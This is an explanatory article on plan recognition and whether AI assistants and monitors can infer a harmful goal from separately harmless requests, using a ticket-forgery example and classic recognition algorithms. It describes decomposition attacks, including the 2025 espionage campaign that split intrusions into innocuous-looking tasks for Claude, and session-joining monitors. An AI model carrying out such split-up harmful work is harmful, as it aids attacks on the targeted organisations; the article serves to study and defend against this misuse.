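# Can an AI assistant recognize a user's overall plan from separate requests?

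## The problem: one purpose, many small requests

Plan recognition is the task of inferring a person's goal, and the steps they mean to take to reach it, from some of their actions. The subject developed in the 1970s in both psychology and artificial intelligence. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) describes how an observer makes sense of someone's actions by guessing the goal and then fitting the actions together as a plan for reaching it. The paper presents a computer system, BELIEVER, as a psychological theory of how people do this. Researchers have since built plan recognizers for story understanding, help systems, care of the elderly and the detection of computer intrusions.

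This old problem now arises with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People bring them large jobs in small pieces, mostly because that is how people work, and the assistant can usually answer each piece without knowing what it is for. Occasionally, the assistant would decline the whole job if the user asked for it outright. A decomposed request is a harmful task split into parts that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines this as a harmful intent and a sequence of sub-requests that together accomplish it, though none can alone.

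Suppose a user asks an assistant four things over a week: what security features concert tickets have, how to print sharp images at home, how to take good photos for online listings, and which resale sites people use. The user may be forging concert tickets, but the same four requests would also make sense from someone writing an anti-fraud guide for a venue, which has to cover the features that door staff check, the quality an amateur copy can reach, the photos that lure buyers in, and the sites where buyers get cheated.

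A goal is the end state a person is trying to reach, here a batch of saleable fakes or a finished guide. A plan is the steps the person means to take to get there. Goal recognition identifies only the goal. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) defines plan recognition as identifying the steps as well. An observation is one piece of evidence available to the recognizer, which for an assistant is usually a request. A session is one conversation, from opening to closing. If the user closes the window after each of the four questions, each session contains one observation, and an assistant without access to earlier sessions never sees more than one question at a time.

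Even a recognizer with all four has only fragments of the plan. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) treats observations as an ordered part of the full plan and measures how much of it they make up, so four observed steps out of ten count as 40 percent. It also assumes that every observed action is accurate. That suits a robot moving boxes better than a person typing questions. Someone who asks about printing hasn't necessarily printed anything, and people ask about many things they never do. Most of a forger's or guide-writer's work also happens away from the assistant.

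### Weighing the two goals

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) works through a case with the same structure. Someone gets a gun, which could be a step in hunting or in robbing a bank, and then goes to a bank, which could be part of a robbery or of cashing a check. Kautz's method selects the explanation with the fewest separate purposes. One robbery explains both observations, while the innocent explanation requires both a hunting trip and a check to cash, so the method infers a robbery unless it has information ruling one out. Applied to the tickets, the same rule would overlook the possibility that a user had four unrelated reasons for asking four questions.

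What the method lacks is any sense of how common each plan is to begin with. Goldman, Geib and Miller, in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (first presented in 1999, reposted in 2013), made this criticism, and Kautz had already granted that probabilistic methods have the advantage here. The probabilistic remedy is Bayes' rule. The recognizer gives each possible goal a prior, which is how probable the goal is before the evidence. It then asks how probable these requests would be if the user had that goal; this is the likelihood. Multiplying the two for each goal, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, or how probable the goal is after the evidence:

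$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Here *G* is one goal, *O* is the set of observations so far, and the sum runs over every candidate goal *G′*. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) defines the solution of a goal-recognition problem as this posterior probability for each goal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has a 10 percent chance of being a forger and a 90 percent chance of being a guide-writer. Both are equally likely to ask about security features, so the first request changes nothing. If a forger is three times as likely as a guide-writer to ask about home printing, that request raises the chance of forging to 25 percent. If a forger is also twice as likely to ask about listing photos and one and a half times as likely to ask about resale sites, those requests raise it to 40 and then 50 percent.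 Forging is now as likely as guide-writing, though a reasonable person wouldn't call any of the requests suspicious.

The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the requests are independent once the goal is fixed. This is doubtful, because someone who asks about listing photos will probably ask about resale sites next, whatever they are selling. The second is that there are only two possible goals. The formal problem usually comes with a list of candidate goals that includes the true one, but an assistant has no such list. If the calculation also included a user selling old concert posters, some of that 50 percent would have to go to them.

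The requests a user doesn't make are also evidence of their plan. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a space-station operator who opens a panel and starts a generator, either to get more power or as the first step in making more oxygen. The longer the operator goes without starting the oxygen equipment, the better the first explanation becomes. Similarly, a long run of questions about tickets, with none about how door staff should check them, would be some evidence against the guide being the user's purpose.

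The likelihoods usually come from an assumption about how people choose. Under noisy rationality, people usually, but not always, take easier or better routes to their goals. If an action would be a pointless detour for one goal but a direct step towards another, it is evidence for the second. People do take detours, so a recognizer that assumed perfect efficiency would rule out writing a guide as soon as the user asked a question that a guide-writer did not strictly need to ask. According to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), classical recognizers often assumed near-optimal behaviour, and later methods that relaxed this assumption worked better when people's behaviour was less than optimal.

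### Counting the mistakes

A posterior of 50 percent does not block anything. Someone has to set a threshold, and any threshold produces errors of two kinds. A monitor is a separate system that reads an interaction and can flag or block it. Suppose one reads 1,000 conversations (the counts are again invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plan | 80 | 20 | 100 |
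| Harmless purpose | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 45 of 900 (including a wrongly flagged guide-writer), or 5 percent. Precision also depends on how common harmful plans are in the traffic, so it can fall sharply as they become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

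When a plan spans many requests, what counts as a case also matters. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) count a whole campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, but count false positives per conversation. Under the campaign-level count, a monitor that stops the last request of a long campaign gets the same recall as one that stops the first, so they also measure how many turns the attacker gets before the monitor flags a harmful one.

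### Users who ignore the recognizer, help it or resist it

How much a request reveals depends on what the user wants the recognizer to know. In *Beyond question answering*, Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) began from the fact that people who ask a computer questions expect it to respond to goals they have not stated. Kautz and, separately, Goldman and colleagues credit a 1981 version of the three researchers' work with distinguishing keyhole recognition from intended recognition. The observed person is unaware of the recognizer in keyhole recognition, while in intended recognition the person acts in order to be understood, and the recognizer can rely on that.

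Geib and Goldman's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (2001) considers people who resist having their plans recognized, such as a computer intruder. A recognizer can't assume that it sees everything such a person does, so it has to reason about steps they may have taken unobserved. Geib and Goldman still assumed that the observations it did receive were true, but warned that a hostile setting puts that in doubt too. Pereira calls this obstructed recognition, though the more common term is adversarial recognition. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority of methods were designed for the keyhole setting instead.

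An assistant meets all three situations without knowing which one it is in. Ordinary users tend to combine two of them, because they word each request so that the assistant will understand it, but few explain the project behind it. The guide-writer who starts with "this is for a venue" is helping the assistant recognize the plan. If the same person asks only a question about printers, the assistant is in the keyhole situation. The forger who spreads the questions over a week may be resisting recognition, or may just have been busy.

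When a user wants their plan recognized, a stated purpose is about the best evidence there is. But the forger can also say "this is for a venue", so a stated purpose is much weaker evidence if the user might be hiding the plan. To judge how much weaker, the recognizer has to estimate how likely that is. It needs the same estimate to interpret missing requests, because a user who never asks how door staff check tickets may have no interest in the answer, or may have asked another assistant.

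### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, detected suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, making thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

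The attackers' software divided the work into separate technical tasks, each of which, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". It also tracked progress and gathered results across sessions. Each instance of Claude therefore had only its part of the attackers' overall plan.

According to Anthropic, the campaign's sustained activity led to its detection. Investigators then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as they identified them, notifying affected organizations and working with the authorities. Brown and colleagues describe this as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic does not describe it that way in its own report, though it is hard to see how anyone could map an operation spread over several accounts without joining the records. Brown and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the design of standard monitors,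 which score one context at a time, and propose monitors that join sessions instead.

The case is only partly encouraging as evidence that a plan can be recognized. Anthropic, which had records from many accounts, did work out the plan, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. It gives no start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long this took. It could also see only what happened on Claude.

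On 26 November the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to ask Anthropic to testify about the case at a hearing on 17 December. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that the method has since spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The investigators chose those cases because they were notable, so the report shows the range of actors using the method but not how common it is.

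### Intention, capability and response

Discussions of such cases often fail to separate what the user intends, what the assistant's replies so far enable, and what the assistant should do. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others, even for the same four requests.

A user can intend something long before showing any sign of it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* separates the first message in which an AI agent commits to the harmful intent, the tool call that carries it out, and the first point at which the agent commits to anything harmful. In one example, a monitor gets credit for recognizing the harm at either message 25 or around message 68. A flag at message 1 would be far too early, and one at message 71 would be too late because the harm is already complete. These are all points in the agent's record, and the user may have settled on the goal before typing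 anything or drifted into it halfway through.

What a user can do with a set of answers depends on what the answers add up to. *Magnet* (2026) has an expert break a harmful objective, such as phishing, into sub-capabilities that together make up the whole, then gives each one to a fresh assistant with no shared history. Whether the pieces add up to the objective does not depend on anyone's intentions. The forger and the guide-writer end the week with the same four answers, so if those are enough to forge a ticket, the guide-writer can forge one too. Equally, a determined forger may learn only what a printer manual and an afternoon of browsing would have taught them. Checking whether answers add up to a harmful objective requires someone to have listed its parts beforehand, which is easier for a known crime than for a new one.

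Neither answer settles how the assistant should respond, because refusing one part of a plan means refusing it to everyone who needs it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) assembles 91 tasks that need 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functionality, about 31 per piece. Refusing any of these harmless requests would be over-refusal. The paper concludes that if the service cannot tell them from the attacker's requests, stronger protection necessarily means more false blocks.

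Besides answering or refusing, an assistant can also ask what the information is for, keep to generalities, or answer three questions and decline the fourth. The right choice depends as much on the request as on how likely the user is to be planning harm. Naming a few well-known resale sites risks very little, even if there is a 50 percent chance that the user is planning forgery. But step-by-step help with copying one venue's hologram would be hard to defend even if that chance were only 10 percent.

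## Plan libraries: matching requests to known plans

The oldest way to recognize a plan is to look it up in a plan library, a collection of goals and the steps that usually lead to them. Someone has to write the library before recognition can happen. The recognizer compares each observation with the library's steps and keeps the goals that can explain everything seen so far.

Henry Kautz and James Allen gave this method its standard form in *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986), and Kautz developed it further in a 1991 chapter. Their library is a hierarchy in which some links join an action to the larger activity it is part of, and others join a specific activity to a more general one. In Kautz's cooking example, making marinara sauce is a step in both spaghetti marinara and chicken marinara. An observer who sees only the sauce can't tell which dish is coming, but can conclude that the cook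 is preparing a meal, because both dishes are meals. If the cook then makes noodles, a step in any pasta dish, spaghetti marinara is the only single dish that explains both actions.

The cook could instead be making the sauce and noodles for two separate dishes or to stock the freezer, so Kautz's method has to add assumptions to reach its conclusion. It assumes that the library is complete, so every action belongs to some plan in it, and it prefers the explanation with the fewest plans.

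### A library for the ticket example

Suppose someone writes a library with three goals and five steps:

| Request | Forge tickets | Write an anti-fraud guide | Sell old concert posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features of tickets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Printing sharp images at home | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taking photos for listings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Popular resale sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How door staff should check tickets | No | Yes | No |

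The first request, about security features, rules out poster-selling as the whole explanation. Forgery and the guide both remain possible after all four requests, because both plans contain all four steps. Only a question about door staff would distinguish them, by ruling out forgery.

That last elimination is only as reliable as the table. A real forger might well ask how door staff check tickets, to find out what a fake has to get past. If the person who wrote the library didn't think of this, the recognizer would rule out forgery because of a question that should have counted as evidence for it.

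The result here also depends heavily on the fewest-plans rule. If users can have several goals at once, each of the first two requests could serve either of two goals, and each of the next two could serve any of three, so there are 36 ways to assign the four requests to goals. The rule discards the 34 that involve more than one goal, including the ordinary case of someone who is writing a guide and also selling some posters.

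If the user also asks how long to roast a chicken, no stored plan includes that question, so a recognizer that had to explain every request from the library would rule out every goal. Kautz suggests adding a catch-all plan called Error, which can account for any single action. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, instead let any action be a goal itself. Either addition explains the chicken question separately and keeps the two ticket goals as possibilities.

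### Ranking the goals that survive

Matching alone doesn't show whether forgery or the guide is more likely. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) separates constructing possible plans from choosing between them, and uses probability to choose. Its rules turn a store of facts about the world into a Bayesian network, a graph in which evidence about one possibility changes the probabilities of others. The method returns the most probable plans in the network.

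As Goldman and colleagues point out, this approach still favours explanations with few plans when the competing hypotheses are equally likely, but it can favour an explanation with more plans when that one is likelier. In an invented example, suppose that on a given day one person in 100 goes hunting, one in 20 cashes a check and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing checks are independent, one person in 2,000 does both. That combination is 500 times as common as robbery, even though robbery explains both the gun and the trip to the bank with a single plan.

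Goldman and colleagues' own model starts from how people carry out plans. A person chooses some goals and a method for each, which determines a list of actions they could take first. When they take one, the model removes it from the list and adds any actions it makes possible. The recognizer works backwards, looking for every combination of goals and methods that could have produced the observed sequence. Because the list can include steps from different plans, the model allows for people who switch between projects.

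Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman built a recognizer called PHATT on this model, and published their fullest account of it in 2009. It treats the library as a kind of grammar, in which goals expand into steps roughly as sentences expand into words. The 2008 paper by Geib and colleagues introduces a faster successor, Yappr, which scores each explanation in much the same way:

$$P(e, O) = \prod_i P(g_i)\;\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m_t}$$

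Here *e* is one explanation of the *n* observations *O*. The first product multiplies the priors of all the goals *gᵢ* in the explanation. The second multiplies the probabilities of the choices of method, *rₜ*. The third multiplies the probabilities of the options the person took, each 1/*mₜ* on the assumption that all *mₜ* options open at that point were equally likely. To get the probability of a goal, the recognizer adds up the scores of all the explanations that include it and divides by the total for all explanations.

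The third product makes a missing action count as evidence. In the space-station example, after the operator opens the panel and starts the generator, the model gives a probability of 0.64 to each of two goals, getting more power and getting more oxygen. (The probabilities add up to more than one because the operator may want both.) The operator then checks the temperature and adjusts the thermostat, but still does not start the oxygen equipment. According to Goldman and colleagues, the probability of the power goal rises to 0.83 and that of the oxygen goal falls to 0.31.

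The same calculation has a large effect in the ticket example. Suppose each user has one goal and asks the questions in its column of the table in random order. A forger has four to choose from, then three, two and one, so any particular order has a probability of 1/24. A guide-writer starts with five, so the probability of asking those same four in that order, leaving the door staff until last, is 1/120. The four questions are therefore five times as probable from a forger as from a guide-writer. If 10 percent of these users are forgers, the probability that this one is a forger rises to about 36 percent, entirely because the user has not asked about the door staff. But a guide-writer who works at the venue may already know how its staff check tickets, and the calculation ignores that possibility.

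How the recognizer treats idle questions also matters. Goldman and colleagues note that control-room operators often glance at readings when they have nothing else to do. If the library allows a temperature check only as a step towards raising the temperature, the recognizer will infer with certainty that the operator wants to raise it. Their model therefore includes some probability that a person does something for its own sake.

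An assistant can easily get this probability badly wrong. Suppose one user in 1,000 asks any given ticket question out of curiosity. A recognizer that treats the four questions as independent will put the chance of a curious user asking all four at one in a trillion, and almost any other explanation, including forgery, will look more likely. But people who are curious about ticket fraud rarely stop at one question. If a tenth of those who ask the first question out of curiosity go on to ask the rest, the real figure is one in 10,000, which could easily exceed the share of users who are forgers.

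### Libraries in conversation

Much of the early work on plan recognition was about conversation, where the speaker usually wants the listener to understand. In 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault modelled a train station clerk. A passenger who asks when the Montreal train leaves probably wants to board it, and so also needs to know the gate. A helpful clerk will mention the gate without being asked. Their system could make this inference partly because its passengers had only two possible goals, boarding a train and meeting one.

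The method reversed the library's rules: if a plan includes an action, then seeing the action suggests the plan. Kautz objected that such rules generate "staggering numbers of possible plans" and that the theory did not specify which rules to apply or when to stop. Sandra Carberry's work in the 1980s partly addressed this by tracking a person's goals over a whole dialogue. Her system fitted each new question into the plan it had inferred so far, and was designed on the assumption that the next question would stay close to the part under discussion. In 1986, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner divided conversations into segments that each have a purpose, some serving the purpose of a larger segment. This helps a system detect that a digression has ended and the speaker has returned to an earlier topic. Much of what people do with AI assistants fits Grosz and Sidner's later argument that people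 in conversation often work out a plan together, in which case there may be no finished plan to recognize.

Microsoft's Lumiere project, which Eric Horvitz and colleagues described in 1998, applied plan recognition to office software. Its prototype for Excel used Bayesian networks to infer which task a user needed help with and how likely they were to want help. The evidence included the state of the document, any words the user typed into the help system, and recent actions such as searching through menus or pausing.

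Before building it, the researchers had experts watch people use Excel from another room and send them typed advice. The experts could often work out what people were trying to do, though usually with some uncertainty. When the experts guessed wrong, people tended to try the features mentioned in the advice, which the experts took as a sign that they had guessed right.

An AI assistant that suggests next steps has the same problem. Goldman and colleagues' model partly solves it by not counting the system's own actions as evidence of the user's goal. In their example, two plans share a first step, and each has a probability of 0.67 once the user takes it. If the user then takes a step that belongs to only one plan, that plan becomes certain and the other falls to 0.33. If the system takes that step on the user's behalf, both stay at 0.67. A step the user takes at the assistant's suggestion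 falls between these cases. If a user asks which resale sites are popular after the assistant mentions such sites, the question is weaker evidence of a plan to sell something than if it were unprompted.

Lumiere's research led to the Office Assistant in Office 97, best known for its animated paperclip. Microsoft kept the Bayesian analysis of the questions people typed, but left out the lasting profile of each user and used simpler rules to decide when the character should offer tips. Many users found it irritating. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. The reaction shows how quickly people tire of a program that interrupts them with bad guesses, but it is poor evidence against Lumiere's inference methods, many of which never shipped.

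### Too many explanations, and too few plans

When people pursue several goals at once, the number of possible explanations can grow exponentially. In Kautz's worst case, *n* observations can be grouped in around 2ⁿ ways, or about a million for 20 requests. Earlier recognizers avoided this by assuming that each new action continued the most recently active plan it could fit. This assumption is reasonable but can be wrong. If a user has just asked about old posters, the recognizer will assign a question about photos for a listing to the posters, even if the photos are for the tickets.

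Geib and colleagues measured how long it takes to consider every possibility. They generated libraries of 100 goals and gave PHATT and Yappr error-free sequences of nine actions, each from a single plan. When the steps of each plan had a fixed order, PHATT took an average of 41 milliseconds and Yappr 7. When the steps could come in any order, PHATT failed to finish even with several minutes per case, and Yappr took almost 16 seconds. Computers are much faster now, but the running time still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Questions to an assistant are close to the unordered case, since a user can ask about security features and printers in either order.

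Steps that several plans share make this worse. Photos for a listing fit all three goals in the small ticket library, but they would fit thousands in a library that covered everything people use an assistant for. Most of those goals would be harmless, so the match would reveal very little about the user's plan.

A larger library still won't contain every plan. Kautz restricted the method to stereotypical behaviour, where someone can list all the ways of reaching a goal in advance, and called the inability to recognize new plans a serious limitation. If any action can be its own goal, the recognizer keeps working when a plan isn't in the library, but it then treats the steps of one project as unrelated actions. Someone who splits a harmful project into separate requests relies on this mistake.

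What people type also differs from what a library contains. Kautz assumed that the recognizer receives neat descriptions of actions, but an assistant might get a question about why black ink smudges on glossy card. The system has to translate that question into "printing sharp images at home" before it can look for a matching plan. Language models are good at this, so it is a smaller obstacle than it was in 1991, but a wrong translation can still make an innocent request match a harmful plan.

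### Who writes the library?

Computer intrusion is one of the better subjects for a plan library because attacks tend to go through recognizable stages. The hand-written library in Geib and Goldman's 2001 paper includes three goals for an intruder. One is stealing data, which takes five steps: scanning the system, breaking in, gaining full privileges, copying the data and deleting the traces. The order of the steps lets the recognizer infer some actions it did not observe. If it observes only a break-in and some deleted logs, it can infer that the intruder scanned the system first and cleaned up afterwards. Allowing for at most one further hidden action, it finds nine possible sequences and rates theft and vandalism as equally likely.

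The closest modern equivalent is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by their immediate purpose, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. This gives a recognizer a good list of steps and the purpose of each, but not complete plans with a required order or the probability that a given person is following one.

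The catalogue also leaves out harmless projects that use the same techniques, which may be the most serious omission for an assistant. A company may hire a security tester to break into its own network, and the tester's questions will match the catalogue as well as an intruder's do. If the library contains only attacks, the assistant can interpret those questions only as part of an attack. Similarly, every match in the ticket library would look suspicious if someone deleted the columns for guides and posters. The catalogue covers only computer intrusion, so it would be no use for recognizing ticket forgery.

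Language models could in principle write the missing entries, both harmful and harmless. The nearest published test concerns planning rather than recognition. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn written descriptions of problems into formal models that a planning program could use. For the hierarchical models, the language model had to specify how larger tasks break down into smaller ones, which is also how a plan library is structured. 1 percent of the hierarchical models had valid syntax, compared with 20 percent of the non-hierarchical ones.

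This was a baseline method, and the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. Syntax is also the easier part, since a program can detect errors and send them back for correction. But the descriptions in the test listed every available action, so the language model did not have to generate any. Writing a library for an assistant requires listing all the ways people might forge a ticket and all the innocent reasons they might have for asking the same questions. A syntax checker cannot detect that one of these is missing. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) describes later methods as more flexible in this respect, because they use a planner to generate possible plans from the observations instead of taking them from a fixed library.

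## Recognition through planning: costs and landmarks

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) uses a planner in place of the plan library. Someone describes what people can do with printers, paper and resale sites, and the planner puts together the plans for forging a ticket, so nobody has to list them.

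Their recognition problem has four parts. The domain describes the facts that can be true and the actions that can change them, including what each action requires and costs. The starting state lists the facts that are true at the beginning. The third part is a list of candidate goals. The fourth is the observations, which are the actions the recognizer has seen, in order but possibly with gaps. A plan fits the observations if it contains all of them in that order, even if it also contains other actions.

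A planner can also do what a plan library does. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (written in 2009, published in 2016), Ramírez and Geffner show how to translate a plan library into a planning domain. A planner also handles people with two simultaneous goals more easily, because it can search for the lowest-cost way to reach both. Working out how someone would combine two separate library entries is much harder.

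### From perfect plans to probable ones

The 2009 method keeps a candidate goal only if an optimal plan for it fits the observations. In one example, someone is restacking six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees the person lift T off A, lift R off E, and then pick up T from the table. A 14-move plan for "tray" can include all three actions, but the other two words would take longer, so "tray" is the only goal left.

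This method works only if people never waste a move, and it can't rank the goals it keeps. Ramírez and Geffner dealt with both problems a year later in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. In their example, a walker crosses a grid towards one of six places, but not by a shortest route to any of them. The old method would rule out all six, while the new one gives each place a probability that changes as the walk goes on, and ends up favouring the right one.

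For each goal, the new method compares two costs. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations, *c(G, O)*. The other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not fit them, *c(G, ¬O)*, because it leaves out at least one observed action or puts them in a different order. The model assumes that a plan becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, so the probabilities of seeing and not seeing these observations are proportional to

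$$e^{-\beta\,c(G,O)} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-\beta\,c(G,\neg O)}$$

Since the two probabilities must add up to one, the likelihood is

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta D}}, \qquad D = c(G,O) - c(G,\neg O)$$

If the observed actions are on the best route to the goal, *D* is negative and the likelihood is above 0.5, while a detour makes *D* positive and puts the likelihood below 0.5. The recognizer then combines the likelihoods with the priors using Bayes' rule.

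The positive number *β* (beta) sets how strongly people are assumed to prefer lower-cost plans. With *β* close to zero, every likelihood is close to 0.5, so the observations barely help distinguish one goal from another. With a very large *β*, the likelihood is close to 1 for any goal with a negative *D* and close to 0 for any goal with a positive one. The planner doesn't supply *β*, so someone has to choose it or estimate it from how people behave.

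Ramírez and Geffner use a grid example to explain why they don't simply compare the lowest-cost fitting plan with the lowest-cost plan of any kind. A walker has three possible destinations further up the grid, one directly above and one off to each side. If the walker can't move diagonally, a step up is on a shortest route to all three, so that comparison would treat them equally. But every shortest route to the destination directly above starts with a step up, while shortest routes to the other two can also start with a step sideways. The step up is therefore better evidence for the destination directly above, and their method counts it that way.

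An ordinary planner can calculate both costs. For each observed action, Ramírez and Geffner add to the domain a marker that switches on only if the action happens after all the earlier observed ones. The planner then solves two problems for each goal, one requiring the last marker to be on and the other requiring it off. With 20 candidate goals, it solves 40 problems.

### The ticket example with costs

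Suppose the candidates for the four ticket questions are forgery, the anti-fraud guide and a scrapbook of old tickets. Each step, including each question, costs 1, and *β* is 1. The recognizer ignores the order of the questions, which requires only a small change to the method. The step counts are invented.

A forger who skips one of the questions has to use trial and error instead, which adds three steps overall. A guide-writer can ask a colleague instead, which adds one step. Someone making a scrapbook has no use for listing photos or resale sites, so asking about them adds two steps.

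| | Forgery | Anti-fraud guide | Scrapbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with all four questions | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Cheapest plan without all four | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| *D* | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Likelihood | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Posterior, equal priors | 53% | 41% | 7% |
| Posterior, priors 1:1000:1000 | 0.1% | 86% | 14% |

With equal priors, which Ramírez and Geffner used in their experiments, forgery is the most likely goal, at 53 percent. If there are 1,000 guide-writers and 1,000 scrapbook-makers for every forger, the probability of forgery given the same four questions is about 0.1 percent.

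The questions do little to distinguish forgery from writing the guide. A forger is only 1.3 times as likely as a guide-writer to ask them, and with these costs no choice of *β* can raise that ratio above 1.34. If a monitor reported a 53 percent probability of forgery, that figure would come mostly from its assumption that forgers are as common as guide-writers.

The formula also considers only the best plan of each kind. Ramírez and Geffner give the case of four equally good plans for a goal, only one of which fits the observations. If people choose among them at random, the likelihood should be 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5. They consider this simplification reasonable when one plan is clearly better than the others. It is less reasonable for a goal like learning about home printing, which someone could pursue in dozens of equally easy ways.

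One remedy is top-k planning, which generates many good plans for each goal and adds up their probabilities. But *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) reports that it needs about 1,000 plans to match the results of the 2010 method. Another approach, Bayesian inverse planning, models each choice the person makes.

### Counting the steps nobody can skip

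A landmark is a fact or action that every successful plan for a goal must include. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) score each candidate goal by the share of its landmarks that the person has already reached. This means the recognizer doesn't have to compute any complete plans.

In their main example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees the person lift E off A and put it on D. By then, 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED have been reached, compared with 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD. RED is therefore the best guess, and it is correct, but four of its six reached landmarks were already true before the first move.

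The method can also fill in gaps in the observations by counting the landmarks that must come before an observed one, even if they weren't observed themselves. In a variant of the method, landmarks that several goals share count for less. A landmark has a weight of 1 if it belongs to a single goal and a third if it belongs to three. With these weights, RED scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42.

Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always ranks first or ties for first if the observer sees the whole plan without errors. They have to exclude cases where one candidate goal is part of another, because the smaller goal then looks more complete until the person goes past it. For example, someone who wants to forge a ticket must first learn how tickets are protected, and at that stage a landmark recognizer would favour simple curiosity about tickets.

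The scores are also not probabilities, and they do not depend on priors. Suppose forgery has five landmarks: knowing the security features, having the right paper, having a printed copy, having a buyer and handing over the fake. The guide has three: knowing the features, finishing the text and giving it to the staff. If the four ticket questions establish only that the user knows the features, forgery scores 20 percent and the guide 33 percent. The guide scores higher because it has fewer landmarks, and the scores would be the same if forgers outnumbered guide-writers.

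None of the questions is a landmark, since the user could have found the answers elsewhere. An assistant is also unlikely to see the landmarks that would best identify a forger, such as the printed copy and the buyer.

### Speed and accuracy

All of these methods avoid or approximate a calculation that is hard in general. Classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting state and the effect of every action, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The time that every known exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Geffner (2018) notes in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that planning is NP-complete when the plan's length has a fixed limit. A computer can then check a proposed plan quickly, but finding one may still take a very long time.

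*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proves that recognition by comparing costs is also PSPACE-complete. Finding every landmark for a goal is PSPACE-complete too, so landmark recognizers look for only some of them. They work backwards from the goal. If every action that produces a necessary fact has the same precondition, that precondition may be a landmark too. To check, the program removes all the actions that could make the precondition true, then runs a fast test of whether the goal can still be reached in a simplified version of the problem where actions never undo anything.

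Landmark methods can be much faster in practice. In the 15 domains that Pereira and colleagues tested, their methods never took more than about 0.7 seconds, while the 2009 method took up to 25 seconds and the 2010 method up to the time limit of 1,200 seconds. Top-k recognition ran out of time in every domain but one. The landmark methods were also often more accurate, but mainly when the recognizer returned every goal that scored within 10 or 20 percentage points of the best. This makes it easier to include the right goal but sometimes produces a longer list. When 30 percent of the plan or less had been observed, the landmark methods were usually no more accurate than the older ones, and sometimes less accurate.

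Meneguzzi and colleagues use linear programming as a compromise. Their program works out roughly how often each action must occur in a plan that reaches the goal and fits the observations, without putting the actions in order. This gives a lower bound on the plan's cost, which takes the place of the exact cost in the comparison. They tested the three methods on the same problems and scored them by the overlap between the goals each method returned and the goals it should have returned, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for people who followed the cheapest plan:

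| | Cost comparison | Landmarks | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps seen | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 50% of steps seen | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| All steps seen | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average with random extra steps | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Average time without extra steps | 0.29 s | under 0.05 s | 0.63 s |

Meneguzzi and colleagues describe linear programming as twice as fast as cost comparison, but in their own results it took about twice as long.

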